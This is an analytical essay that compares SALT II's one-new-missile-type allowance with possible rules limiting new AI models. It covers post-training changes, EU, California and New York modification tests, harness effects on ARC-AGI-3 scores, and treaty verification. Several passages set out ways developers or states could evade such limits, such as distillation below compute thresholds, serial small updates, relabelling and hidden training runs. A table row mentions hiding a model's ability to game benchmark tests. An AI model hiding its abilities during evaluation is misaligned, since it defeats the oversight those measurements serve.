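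The summary does not identify which programs Moscow slowed for the sake of arms control, or which limits were responsible. The ceilings on launchers are a more likely cause than the one-new-type allowance, which affected only missiles that could not pass as modifications of existing ones. The ceilings affected every program, because a country under a ceiling can add new missiles only as fast as it retires old ones.

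### Were the missiles less capable?

SALT II's cap of ten reentry vehicles made little difference to the MX, since the Air Force kept to ten even after the United States abandoned the treaty. Limits on reentry vehicles could have mattered much more for the Soviet Union, whose planners had considered putting 38 warheads on the SS-18 and 18 on the SS-19. In 1985 the Soviet Union had 278 improved SS-18s with MIRVs and 360 improved SS-19s, which together carried 4,940 warheads. With the larger loads, they could have carried about 17,000. Such missiles might have been impractical anyway. The limit that ruled them out also applied to existing types, so it would have constrained Moscow even if the treaty had allowed any number of new ones.

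Limits on reentry vehicles did not stop improvements in accuracy, which mattered most for attacking silos. The National Intelligence Council judged in 1986 that SALT did not affect the accuracy or reliability of Soviet missiles "in any way," and that both would improve whether or not the limits remained. Engineers on both sides improved the guidance in old missiles.

The American upgrades were especially cheap. According to Arkin and colleagues, a program to find and correct sources of error in Minuteman III's software and hardware cost $13 million. By the end of 1985 the Air Force had upgraded about 400 of the 550 missiles, and guidance improvements had made Minuteman III 25 percent more accurate. If that means the miss distance fell by a quarter, each warhead became about 1.8 times as effective against a silo by the standard approximation. The even older Minuteman II became 38 percent more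 accurate, which on the same assumption made its warhead about 2.6 times as effective.

These upgrades also weaken the argument that a country with only one new type would fall behind. The Soviet Union made its largest gains against silos by improving the SS-18. Even if allowed no new missiles, each country would have become much better at destroying the other's silos during the 1980s.

### Did the money go elsewhere?

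Administration officials did claim that SALT II would save money on strategic forces as a whole. Brown estimated that planned American forces would cost about $50 billion over fiscal years 1980 to 1985 with the treaty, and that matching a larger Soviet buildup without it would cost $60 billion to $80 billion. These savings depended on forecasts of the Soviet buildup, which Lehman and others thought were exaggerated. Eugene Rostow, another critic, argued that limits on numbers would simply shift Soviet effort into quality, which is no cheaper.

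The debate over ratification may even have raised American military spending. Time's *Kissinger's testimony helps concentrate an emerging consensus* reported in August 1979 that Senate approval would almost certainly require an American arms buildup. Henry Kissinger, Brown, the Joint Chiefs and Senator Sam Nunn all favored one.

There is no sign that the allowance diverted American money from ICBMs. It let the United States buy as many MX missiles as would fit under the launcher ceilings, but Congress limited the force to 50 because the missile lacked a survivable base. In 1985 Congress also approved the full $624.5 million the administration requested for Midgetman, although the treaty would still have prohibited flight-testing it.

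Much larger sums went to bombers and submarines. Arkin and colleagues put the total cost of the bomber programs at more than $100 billion. They write that the Trident II submarine missile passed through the 1985 budget intact and "virtually free of criticism," and they expected the Navy to deploy some 4,000 warheads on it, compared with the 500 carried by the 50 MX missiles.

SALT II left submarine missiles unrestricted, which made it easier for the United States to fund Trident II but did not cause it to do so. The United States wanted Trident II before the negotiators dropped the limits on new SLBMs, and submarines at sea avoided the basing problem that had reduced the MX.

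The same freedom benefited the Soviet Union, which put two new SLBMs into service, the SS-N-20 in 1983 and the SS-N-23 in 1986. Their development therefore overlapped with that of the SS-24 and the SS-25. No available Soviet budget figures show whether Moscow moved money between the two groups. A CIA study of Soviet military power through 1980 found only that the overall pace of the buildup had stayed steady under Brezhnev despite the SALT agreements.

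### The end of American observance

Reagan kept to the SALT II limits longer than many of his supporters wanted. In the summer of 1985 a new Trident submarine, the *Alaska*, was about to begin sea trials. Its 24 missile tubes would have put the United States over the limit of 1,200 launchers for missiles with MIRVs. In June Reagan ordered the Navy to dismantle an older Poseidon submarine with 16 tubes. Arkin and colleagues counted that the United States then had 550 Minuteman IIIs and 648 submarine launchers, for a total of 1,198.

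Reagan said he would continue this policy as long as the Soviet Union showed comparable restraint and pursued arms reductions at the talks in Geneva. His administration was sharply divided over compliance. It had already accused Moscow of violating the treaty with the SS-25 but had not decided how to respond. The treaty expired that December with no replacement, so any further restraint was voluntary.

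In May 1986 Reagan ended the commitment. He said the Soviet Union had not kept its promise to observe the SALT agreements and had shown no readiness for mutual restraint. He said the United States would in future base its forces on the Soviet threat and not on the standards in SALT.

The United States stayed within the limits for another six months. The Navy retired two more Poseidon submarines as the next Trident submarine arrived, which left 1,190 launchers with MIRVs. The United States first broke SALT II that November by adding a bomber, not by testing a second new ICBM. The Air Force put its 131st bomber with long-range cruise missiles into service, which brought the combined total of these bombers and MIRV launchers to 1,321, one above the limit.

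In September 1986 the National Intelligence Council estimated what the Soviet Union would do without SALT limits. The chairman of the Joint Chiefs, who had requested the estimate, told the analysts to assume that new arms control limits were unlikely and that Moscow would choose to expand. The Soviet Union then had about 10,000 long-range nuclear weapons.

| | Within SALT II limits | Without limits |
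|---|---|---|
| 1990 | about 12,000 | 12,000–14,000 |
| 1996 | 14,000–15,000 | 16,000–20,000 |

The analysts thought there might be "little appreciable difference" between the two forces in 1990, which supports the critics of 1979. They expected Moscow to replace most of its strategic weapons with new or modernized ones by the mid-1990s even if it stayed within the limits. The gap for 1996 is larger, but it depends on a deliberate Soviet effort to expand. The analysts thought an effort at the upper end of the range would seriously damage Mikhail Gorbachev's plans to modernize Soviet industry.

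The expected Soviet expansion did not happen, at least among ICBMs. The analysts had thought that without limits, Moscow would probably exceed the ceilings on missiles with MIRVs in 1987 or 1988, but the number of its launchers for ICBMs with MIRVs fell. By Podvig's figures, the Soviet Union had 1,398 ICBM launchers in 1990, the same number it had declared in 1979, and its ICBM warheads stayed between about 6,350 and 6,600 from 1984 to 1990. An American forecast from the early 1980s, which assumed that Moscow would ignore SALT II, had put the number of ICBM warheads in 1988 at about 10,000.

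The two countries also introduced few new types. Apart from the SS-24, the main Soviet addition of the late 1980s was another modified SS-18. The Soviet Union began work on the Topol-M in 1989, but the missile did not fly until after the country dissolved. The United States canceled Midgetman after two flights.

If the allowance had been holding back nearly finished missiles, some should have flown soon after 1986. None did, which is fairly good evidence that neither country had any. It is weaker evidence about what a longer treaty would have prevented, because a missile ordered in 1986 would not have flown until the early 1990s. By then the two countries had signed START I and the Soviet Union could no longer afford to build new ICBMs at its old pace.

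## What would count as a new AI model?

SALT II could define a new missile by its stages, its propellant and a five percent limit on changes in size and weight, because much of a missile's performance depends on those features. AI models have no comparable set of agreed measurements. Developers keep changing a model after they build it, and some of its performance comes from software outside the model.

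Several governments have nevertheless written tests for new or modified models. The European Commission looks at how much computation another company spends on modifying a model. California and New York largely let developers decide when a modified model is different enough to report. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent on a set of puzzle games with one piece of surrounding software and 99.9 percent with another. None of the governments' tests would clearly detect that difference.

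### How a model changes after its first training run

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, that turn an input into an output. The developer sets them in a long first training run, called pre-training. The model predicts the next fragment of text over and over across a huge collection, and the training software adjusts the weights to reduce the errors. The result is the base model, which the developer can then improve in several ways:

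- It can continue training the model on more text, such as newer documents or a specialist collection.
- It can use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many tasks, a program or another model scores the attempts, and the training software makes high-scoring behavior more likely.
- It can distill the model, which means training a second model to imitate the first one's answers. The second model is often smaller but keeps much of the ability.
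- It can connect the model to tools, such as a search engine or a program that runs code the model writes.
- It can let the model do more computation per answer, so that it works through a problem at greater length.

Continued training and reinforcement learning change a model's weights, and distillation produces a second set of weights. Adding tools or extra computation does not change the weights. Both additions depend on the harness, the software that passes inputs to the model, runs its tools and stores its notes.

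Outsiders can build a harness too. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the technical report of a reasoning competition, describes "refinement loops," which try a task, use feedback on the result to improve the attempt, and try again. Some entrants built such loops around commercial AI systems.

### Old names and new names

No rule connects a model's name to its training. Developers generally give a distilled model its own name, since it is a separate product. If they retrain existing weights, they can give the result a new version number or keep the old name. They usually keep the old name when they add tools or let the model reason for longer.

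OpenAI's releases in 2026 include examples of both. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a change to how OpenAI's software handled long tasks, after which the model was still GPT-5.6 Sol. The next model in ARC Prize's comparisons, GPT-6 Astra, got a new number and name. Users could run Astra at six levels of reasoning effort, all under that name.

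The jump from 5.6 to 6 suggests a larger change than a one-decimal step would, but it doesn't prove that OpenAI trained a new base model. Version numbers are also an unreliable guide to ability. Anthropic's Fable 5 and Opus 5 share a number, but Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* calls Opus 5 the weaker model.

### The European one-third test

The European Union's AI Act places duties on the "provider" of a general-purpose AI model, normally the company that develops it and puts it on the European market. The Act doesn't specify when a company that modifies someone else's model also becomes a provider. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) set a condition: the company becomes one only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's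 indicative test is whether the modification's training compute (the number of arithmetic operations used in training) is "greater than a third of the training compute of the original model."

This test applies only to other companies. For the original developer, the Commission treats everything after the start of the large pre-training run as the same model. If a developer spent more on reinforcement learning than on pre-training and renamed the result, the Commission would still count only one model. Even so, the developer must keep the model's documentation up to date and, for the most advanced models, keep assessing risks throughout the model's life.

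A modifier that passes the one-third mark has to document its changes, publish a summary of the data it used and follow a copyright policy. If the original model is classed as having "systemic risk," the modifier must also notify the Commission, evaluate the model, report serious incidents and maintain cybersecurity. The Act presumes systemic risk for any model trained with more than 10^25 operations (10 trillion trillion).

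To exceed a third of the computation used to train a model with 3 × 10^25 operations, a modifier would have to use more than 10^25, enough to train a model in the systemic-risk class from scratch. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says modifiers become providers "only in exceptional circumstances."

If a modifier doesn't know the original figure and can't estimate it, the Commission instead uses a threshold of a third of 10^25, or about 3.3 × 10^24, for models with systemic risk. In this example, that would cut the threshold by two-thirds.

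The guidelines are not binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the Commission bases its enforcement on them, and it has been able to fine providers since 2 August 2026.

The Act has a separate concept of "substantial modification" for AI systems, the finished products that companies build around models. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) reports that the EU's AI Office was still preparing guidelines on this concept.

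### "Substantially modified" in California and New York

California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, covers "frontier models," which are general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 operations. A developer must publish a transparency report when it deploys "a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an existing frontier model" (AGORA, *California SB 53*, 2025). The report gives basic facts such as the model's release date, intended uses and restrictions. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments and the role of outside evaluators.

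The law does not define "new" or "substantially modified." It requires the large developers to publish how they decide when a model is "substantially modified enough to require disclosures," so each company writes its own test, much as each side under SALT II made the first judgment about which telemetry the other needed. The California approach is more open, because outsiders can at least read the test and object to it. Anthropic's similar proposal, that developers update their published documentation "if models are substantially modified," doesn't set a threshold either.

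The law is more exact about which models count as frontier models. It counts the operations used in the original training run and in "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications." A model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations would become a frontier model after another 2 × 10^25 operations of reinforcement learning, even if the developer spread the reinforcement learning over twenty small updates.

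New York's RAISE Act follows California closely on these points. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version in March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) gives the trigger in nearly the same words: "a new Frontier Model or a substantially modified version of an existing Frontier Model." Developers must also explain how they decide that a modification is substantial, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law*. A new state office will be able to write regulations, which might eventually define the phrase more precisely.

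| | European Commission guidelines | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who applies the test | a company that modifies another's model | the model's developer | the model's developer |
| Test | more than a third of the original training compute | "new" or "substantially modified" | "new" or "substantially modified" |
| Who sets the threshold | the Commission | the developer | the developer, unless the state makes rules |
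| What it triggers | a provider's duties, for the modification | a transparency report | a transparency report |

None of these rules forbids releasing a new model, so a developer loses little by admitting that it has one. Under SALT II, the Soviet Union would have had to stop testing the SS-25 if it had admitted that the missile was new. If a similar allowance applied to AI, developers would have much more reason to argue about what counts as new, and phrases like "substantially modified" would be too vague to settle the argument.

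### How much can change without a new base model?

The clearest recent measurements come from ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of turn-based puzzle games. The player gets no instructions and has to work out the rules and the goal by trying things. People can solve all of the games.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports tests of the model with two harnesses. The Standard harness is the same for every company's models, and with it Astra carried forward only the notes it chose to keep. The Provider Adapter harness used OpenAI's own features for long tasks, preserving the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condensing long conversations so that the model could keep using earlier work.

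| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | 39.1 |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 |

The two best-known scores, 62.7 and 99.9 percent, come from different harnesses and different effort levels, but the Provider Adapter added at least 35 points at every effort level. Effort also mattered a good deal under the Standard harness, where scores ranged from 17.5 to 62.7 percent, although the lowest came at low effort rather than none. Effort hardly mattered with the Provider Adapter because every score was close to the maximum.

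Astra's 99.9 percent result cost about $18,800 in computation, compared with $26,100 for its 62.7 percent result. So a limit on computation per answer would not have prevented this gain.

OpenAI had found a similar effect in July with GPT-5.6 Sol. The company tripled the model's scores by preserving its reasoning and condensing its conversations. In one game, Sol solved all six levels with OpenAI's harness, while no frontier model had got past the first level with the official one.

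These results are easy to confuse with progress between models. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9 percent with the 7.8 percent Sol scored with the Standard harness. With that harness, Astra scored 62.7 percent, about 55 points more than Sol. Changing the harness then added 36 points at the same effort level, and might have added more if the scale didn't stop at 100.

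A third-party harness may work as well. Strands Agents, which makes open-source software for running AI agents, reports that Opus 5 scored 99.95 percent with its harness, compared with 30.16 percent on the leaderboard. This is weaker evidence than ARC Prize's because the company was testing its own product.

It is scientifically fair to say that Astra's ability never changed and that the Standard harness only kept the model from using what it had already worked out. That is why ARC Prize keeps the Standard harness for comparing models from different companies. But a regulator worried about what people can do with a model would care about the higher score. The results come from a single benchmark of closed games with fixed rules, where remembering earlier moves is a large advantage. A harness may well matter less in work that depends less on memory.

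### Which measurements could a rule use?

A rule on new models could compare training compute, parameter count, architecture (the design of the network) or benchmark scores. Each roughly corresponds to a feature of a missile.

| Measure | Missile counterpart | Can outsiders observe it? | How could a developer game it? | Does it track ability? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | launch-weight | only indirectly | distill from a larger model | roughly |
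| Parameter count | length and diameter | if the weights are public | train the same size for longer | poorly |
| Architecture | stages and propellant | if the weights are public | retrain the same design from scratch | poorly |
| Benchmark score | throw-weight or accuracy | yes, with access to the model | hide ability or choose a weak harness | best, until scores reach the top |

Parameter count is exact, but it is a poor measure of how much training a model has had. For many language models, training compute is about six times the number of parameters multiplied by the number of tokens (fragments of text) in the training data. The Commission's guidelines include one model with 3.8 billion parameters that took 7.5 × 10^22 operations to train, and another with 600 million parameters that took 1.3 × 10^23. The smaller model used nearly twice as much computation because its developer trained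 it on eleven times as much text. *ARC Prize 2025* also describes networks with 7 million parameters that performed competitively on its puzzles without pre-training, although they were specialized for that kind of task.

A rule based on architecture has a different weakness, because it would count a model as a modification if the developer kept the architecture but trained an entirely new set of weights. It might also count a model as new after a minor design change that made no difference to users, whereas a change in a missile's number of stages nearly always means extensive redesign.

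Training compute is a better guide, and regulators already use it. The Commission chose it partly because companies can estimate it easily, but concedes that it is "an imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities." A developer can estimate training compute by multiplying the number of its chips by their speed, the training time and the share of their capacity in use. Outsiders usually know few of these figures.

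The estimates are also loose, since the Commission accepts an error of 30 percent in either direction. Suppose a modifier reports using 30 percent as much compute as the original developer, just under the threshold. If both companies' figures could be off by 30 percent, the true share could be anywhere from 16 to 56 percent. Throw-weight was hard to measure, but a five percent rule would be far harder to enforce for compute if estimates were this rough.

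Distillation is the most obvious way around a compute limit, because the Commission doesn't count the compute used to train the parent model. A company could use 10^26 operations to train a large model that it never releases, then distill it into a smaller one using 5 × 10^24, plus the compute needed to generate any private training data. The smaller model could fall below the 10^25 threshold and still have much of the parent's ability. The Commission can designate such a model as one with systemic risk based on its abilities rather than its training compute.

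Benchmarks measure ability more directly, and an outsider can run one without seeing the weights. But scores depend heavily on the test conditions. Astra scored 62.7 percent with one harness and 99.9 percent with another, which is 59 percent higher. If a five percent rule applied to scores without specifying the harness, that difference would be enough to classify the same model as a new type.

The rule could instead use the best score anyone had obtained, much as SALT II counted every missile of a type as having MIRVs once the type had flown with them. This would stop a developer from choosing a weak harness for the official test. A model could also become "new" without its developer doing anything, if someone like Strands Agents built a better harness for it.

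Benchmarks also become less useful as models improve. Once a model scores 99.9 percent, no later model can improve on that score by five percent. ARC Prize has already gone through three generations of its benchmark and is planning the next. A treaty lasting as long as SALT II would need either much harder tests or an agreed way to replace outdated ones.

### Small updates and the fixed baseline

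A rule also has to specify the earlier model used for comparison. SALT II's fixed comparison date kept a country from turning one missile into another through a series of small changes. AI developers can make such changes much faster because an update doesn't require new hardware.

Suppose a treaty adopted a one-third limit on added training compute and, unlike the Commission's test, applied it to the original developer. The developer starts with a model trained using 100 units of compute, and each update adds 10 percent to the running total.

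| Version | Total compute | Increase over the previous version | Increase over the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 100.0 | | |
| First update | 110.0 | 10% | 10% |
| Second update | 121.0 | 10% | 21% |
| Third update | 133.1 | 10% | 33.1% |
| Fourth update | 146.4 | 10% | **46.4%** |

Every update passes if the rule compares it with the previous version. If the rule compares every update with the original model, the third barely passes and the fourth counts as a new model. With one update a month, the total would reach 314 units after a year, more than three times the original, and no update would count as a new model under the first rule.

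The Commission's own test has a similar gap when several companies modify a model in turn. If one company adds 30 percent to a model's compute and a second adds 30 percent to the new total, the overall increase is 69 percent. The guidelines refer to "the original model," but don't explain whether the second company should compare the compute it added with that of the first developer's model or of the version it received.

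A fixed baseline would need a starting date for each model. SALT II let a new missile's measurements vary during its test flights and then fixed them. For an AI model, the starting date could be its first public release, although a developer might then do as much training as it could before releasing anything.

In one respect, the baseline would be easier to preserve than it was for missiles. The United States could not go back for better data on the SS-13 when the SS-25 appeared, but an AI developer can store an exact copy of a model's weights. Years later, an inspector with access to that copy could run the old and new models on the same test, with the same harness and level of effort. The comparison would still require a working copy of the harness, and the stored weights would have to be the ones the developer released.

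## Would one new model per side slow AI development?

Allowing each country one new AI model would probably cut the number of very large training runs by more than SALT II cut the number of new missiles. Leading companies release models every few months, so even a two-year limit would stop several runs. The limit would slow AI progress less than it would reduce training runs, because companies could use the same computers to improve their existing models.

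Nobody appears to have proposed allowing each side one new AI model, or to have suggested SALT II's one-new-type rule as a precedent for AI. The effects described here are therefore inferences from what the United States and the Soviet Union did with missiles.

### What people have proposed instead

Draft treaties on AI mostly limit the size of training runs. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements. Four would limit either the total computation in a run or the speed of the computers. The strictest would ban runs above 10^24 operations, and the two loosest would ban runs above 10^27, a thousand times more. None of the listed limits applies to the number of runs.

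*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, would ban training above 10^24 operations, about a third of what the Chinese company DeepSeek used for its V3 model. It would also ban post-training above 10^23 operations. People already have copies of many powerful models, and the drafters thought a treaty could stop large modifications to those copies but not their use.

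*The 0.2 OOMs/year target* proposes limiting how fast training runs grow instead. An OOM (order of magnitude) is a factor of ten, so at 0.2 OOMs a year the largest run could grow by about 58 percent annually (10^0.2 ≈ 1.58). Any number of companies could train models of that size.

In July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed the letter "Pacing the Frontier." As Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, they asked the U.S. government to help build tools for slowing AI development in case that became necessary. They did not ask it to slow development immediately. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* uses "pacing" to mean controlling when developers build AI above a specified capability level.

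Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, took up the phrase in September. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, shared limits among democratic countries on the rate of "unchecked AI progress," and an attempt to coordinate with authoritarian governments. He wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress."

His sequel of 30 November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), outlines a possible American law that includes a waiting period before a company could use a much more capable model to help build the next one. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports a proposed wait of 60 to 90 days, which a government agency could extend. Even if every model depended on the one before it, a 90-day wait would leave room for four generations a year.

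Amodei would also block models that crossed certain capability thresholds unless their safety had improved to match. He prefers this to a cap on computation but doesn't specify the thresholds.

Eight days earlier, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had proposed measuring capability by log-perplexity, the average error a model makes in predicting the next token of a text. Lower is better. According to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026), GPT-4 scored about 0.91 on OpenAI's test data and a recent model about 0.76. Pachocki expects important new abilities at 0.68 to 0.70. He wants companies to agree on a level that none will go below until they can monitor AI behavior better.

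Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, objects that companies divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two companies' models predict a passage equally well, with a total error of 760. A model that divides the passage into 1,000 tokens would score 0.76 per token, while one that divides it into 1,250 would score 0.61 and appear to have passed Pachocki's danger zone. Dividing the error by the number of characters would fix this problem, but the companies would still have to agree on the test data.

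OpenAI's leaders repeated the idea in *People must remain in control of the future*. According to Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*, they did not say what the first limit would be, who would verify it or what the penalty for breaking it would be.

The talks between Washington and Beijing are even further from an allowance. In September the two governments agreed to exchange views on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for reporting incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' descriptions, and neither mentions a limit on training. In November the U.S. Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the two countries to share methods for testing advanced models before release, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026).

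### The case against slowing down

Opponents of a slowdown argue that the benefits of AI are too large to postpone and that a rival would take the lead. President Trump rejected Amodei's September plan, saying "whoever wins AI wins," as Alberto recounts in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. The Chinese state-run newspaper Global Times called the plan an attempt to hold back Chinese AI and protect American dominance.

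Amodei considers a pause "both infeasible and undesirable." He doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first, and he thinks companies can build it safely. He also believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. Delay matters to him personally because his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later.

Other critics distrust the people who would enforce a limit. Brivael Le Pogam, the co-founder of an AI video company, argues that Amodei's plan depends on a regulator that nobody controls. He also expects the leading companies to write the rules in their own favor, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). An allowance of one model per country would make this problem worse, because someone would have to decide which company got it.

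The argument about rivals is strongest against a slowdown by only one company or country. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the companies' position to a prisoner's dilemma, in which all would gain from restraint but each loses if it alone holds back. An allowance that bound both countries would address this problem if each could verify the other's compliance. It would not prevent delays to medical research.

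Some politicians think pacing is too weak. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban AI "too powerful for humans to control," as Common Dreams reports in *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026).

### A specific allowance

The effects of an allowance depend on its terms. The table sets out one possible version, with the closest SALT II rule beside each term.

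| | Example for AI | SALT II |
|---|---|---|
| Who holds it | the United States and China, one each | the United States and the Soviet Union, one each |
| What uses it up | starting a pre-training run that will exceed 10^26 operations | first flight test |
| Largest permitted | 10^27 operations | the weight of the SS-19 |
| Changes to existing models | up to a third more training computation than on the agreement's first day | five percent in size or weight |
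| Length | two years | six and a half years |

California uses the lower threshold, 10^26 operations, to define a frontier model. The upper threshold matches the loosest bans in the draft treaties and would allow a model with 50 times the training computation of GPT-4, which used about 2 × 10^25 operations according to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025). Companies rarely publish the training computation of their newest models, so negotiators might find that some had already passed the upper limit.

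A limit that counted only released models would be easier to enforce, because releases are public. But a company could still train as many models as it liked and use them privately, including to build better ones, so the limit would do little more than keep new capabilities from the public. Elon Musk has said that research is unlikely to slow but that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*.

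Internal use would be a better trigger, but it is hard to define because researchers try out unfinished versions of a model throughout its training. The end of training is not a clear event either, since a company can always train a model a little more. The start of training is clearer and comes before anyone can use the model.

Some training runs fail, as some missile launches did, so the agreement could let a country restart its declared run as long as all the attempts together stayed below 10^27 operations.

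Giving the allowance to a country would force its companies to compete for a single training run. The U.S. government could auction the right to do it, choose a company or ask several to train a model together. If each company had an allowance instead, the United States alone would have at least five, for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, and investors could create more by founding new companies.

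### Would each country train the largest model it could?

Each country would probably plan its training run close to 10^27 operations. American officials treated unused weight as a drawback when they compared candidates for the MX, and the reasoning would be stronger for AI. An AI company would give up little by training a large model first because it could then distill it into smaller, cheaper ones, whereas the Air Force could not turn a large missile into a small one.

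Allowing only one new model per side could lead to a larger jump in ability from one model to the next. A company that might otherwise have trained models with 2, 4 and 8 × 10^26 operations, learning from each before starting another, would have reason to go straight to the largest. Safety researchers would then have no intermediate models to study, although they could spend longer on the existing ones.

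How much longer would depend on when the run began. A country that waited could use better training methods and learn from the other side's model. But its companies would lose customers if the other country used its allowance first, so both would probably start early.

### Would companies relabel a second model?

The companies that did not get to train their side's one new model would have a strong reason to call their next models modifications, as Moscow did with the SS-25.

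The one-third limit would still let companies add a lot of computation to existing models. A company with a model trained on 3 × 10^26 operations could add another 10^26, as much as the smallest training run that would use up the allowance. It could also start a new design from some of the old model's weights and change them until almost nothing of the original remained. The added computation would still count toward the limit, so the company would have to stay within it or falsify its records.

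Companies could also train any number of new models just below 10^26 operations. These would be smaller than the permitted model, but they would benefit from improved methods and could specialize in valuable work such as programming.

### Where would the computing power go?

A company that could not start a large run would use its chips for other work, such as post-training within the one-third limit, smaller experiments, or running existing models longer on each problem. SALT II's limit on new missile types similarly did not cover submarine missiles, and both countries built new ones.

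Anthropic delayed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, but continued smaller-scale research. Amodei acknowledges that this research will make up for some, but not all, of the lost time, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026).

The shift matters because pre-training is no longer the only important source of progress. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) argues that recent events have undermined the assumption behind most AI regulation, that larger pre-training runs are the main way to improve models. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) predicts that substantial danger will come from post-training and the use of existing models, and that better algorithms will make dangerous training possible with less and less computation.

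Negotiators could tighten the rule by limiting post-training more strictly. The 2025 draft treaty would cap it at 10^23 operations, a thousandth of what the one-third limit would allow for a model trained with 3 × 10^26 operations. But companies would then have to give up much of their ordinary work, including some that makes models safer.

### Could a company wait out the limit?

SALT II expired before the MX or the SS-24, each side's one allowed new ICBM, entered service. AI companies would find it harder to wait out a two-year limit on new models because AI development moves so quickly.

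The United States deployed the MX about sixteen years after Minuteman III, and SALT II's term of six and a half years was about 40 percent of that interval. If an AI company would otherwise start a new large model every six months, a limit lasting the same share of the interval would last only about ten weeks. At that pace, each company would start four large models in two years. With five U.S. companies, a two-year limit of one new model per side would cut the U.S. total from twenty to one.

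The six-month interval is an assumption, because companies don't usually say when they begin pre-training. New model names appear more often than that. According to Freedom Bunker, Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, but these may share much of their training.

Companies' own estimates also suggest that a two-year wait would be a severe restriction. It would be about seventeen times as long as Anthropic's six-week delay, which Amodei called "very substantial" because the leading American companies are usually within a few months of each other and rarely lead Chinese models by more than six to twelve months (quoted in StanislavKrym, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, 2026).

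The figures also suggest that an equal allowance would affect the two countries differently. If the United States trained its one model immediately and China trained a similar one a year later, China would have closed the gap while American companies waited for the agreement to end. Washington and Moscow accepted one new ICBM each partly because each had a missile it wanted to protect. The leading country in AI would have a less obvious reason to accept the same terms, unless it worried more about the technology than about its rival.

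During the two-year limit, companies could buy chips, collect data and test ideas on small models, just as SALT II let each country design missiles it could not flight-test. When the limit ended, they could start many large runs at once. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* considers a run of 2 × 10^29 operations possible by 2030, which is 10,000 times the size of GPT-4's training run. That would mean almost fourfold growth each year from 2023. At that rate, the largest feasible run would grow about fourteenfold during the two years, so some of the delay would disappear soon after the agreement expired.

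*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) examines how countries might leave such agreements. Countries could reduce the rush of new runs by raising the permitted number gradually instead of removing the limit on a single day.

### What could the other side see?

A missile test is hard to hide because satellites can detect the rocket's hot exhaust. The United States disputed what kind of missile the SS-25 was, but it knew the missile had flown.

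A training run has no comparable public event. It takes place over weeks or months inside a data center that may also be running models for customers. Analysts can see the building and its cooling equipment in satellite images and estimate how much electricity it uses, but they cannot tell from this what the chips are calculating.

A country could easily hide a second training run among its ordinary computing work. An Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip, can perform about 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second during training, so 100,000 of them would reach 10^26 operations in about a month. A country with a million such chips could therefore carry out a forbidden run with a tenth of them, and newer chips would finish sooner.

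Allowing each side one training run would make violations harder to detect. Any large run would violate a total ban, but under an allowance inspectors who found one would also have to establish that it was not the declared run, a restart of it or a permitted update to an older model.

### How far has verification come?

Inspectors would have to show that a country had not done a second run. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) proposes doing this partly by proving which runs took place. If a country can account for everything its chips did, the chips had no time left for a secret run. For example, each chip could save occasional copies of the weights it was working on, and inspectors could check whether the declared training would have produced them. This works only if inspectors also know where the chips are.

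The inspected country would worry about revealing its models' weights and training data, which are commercially and militarily valuable. Cryptographic methods can in principle prove that a calculation took place without revealing its contents. But the 2023 study found that these methods were very inefficient and could not yet handle the largest training runs.

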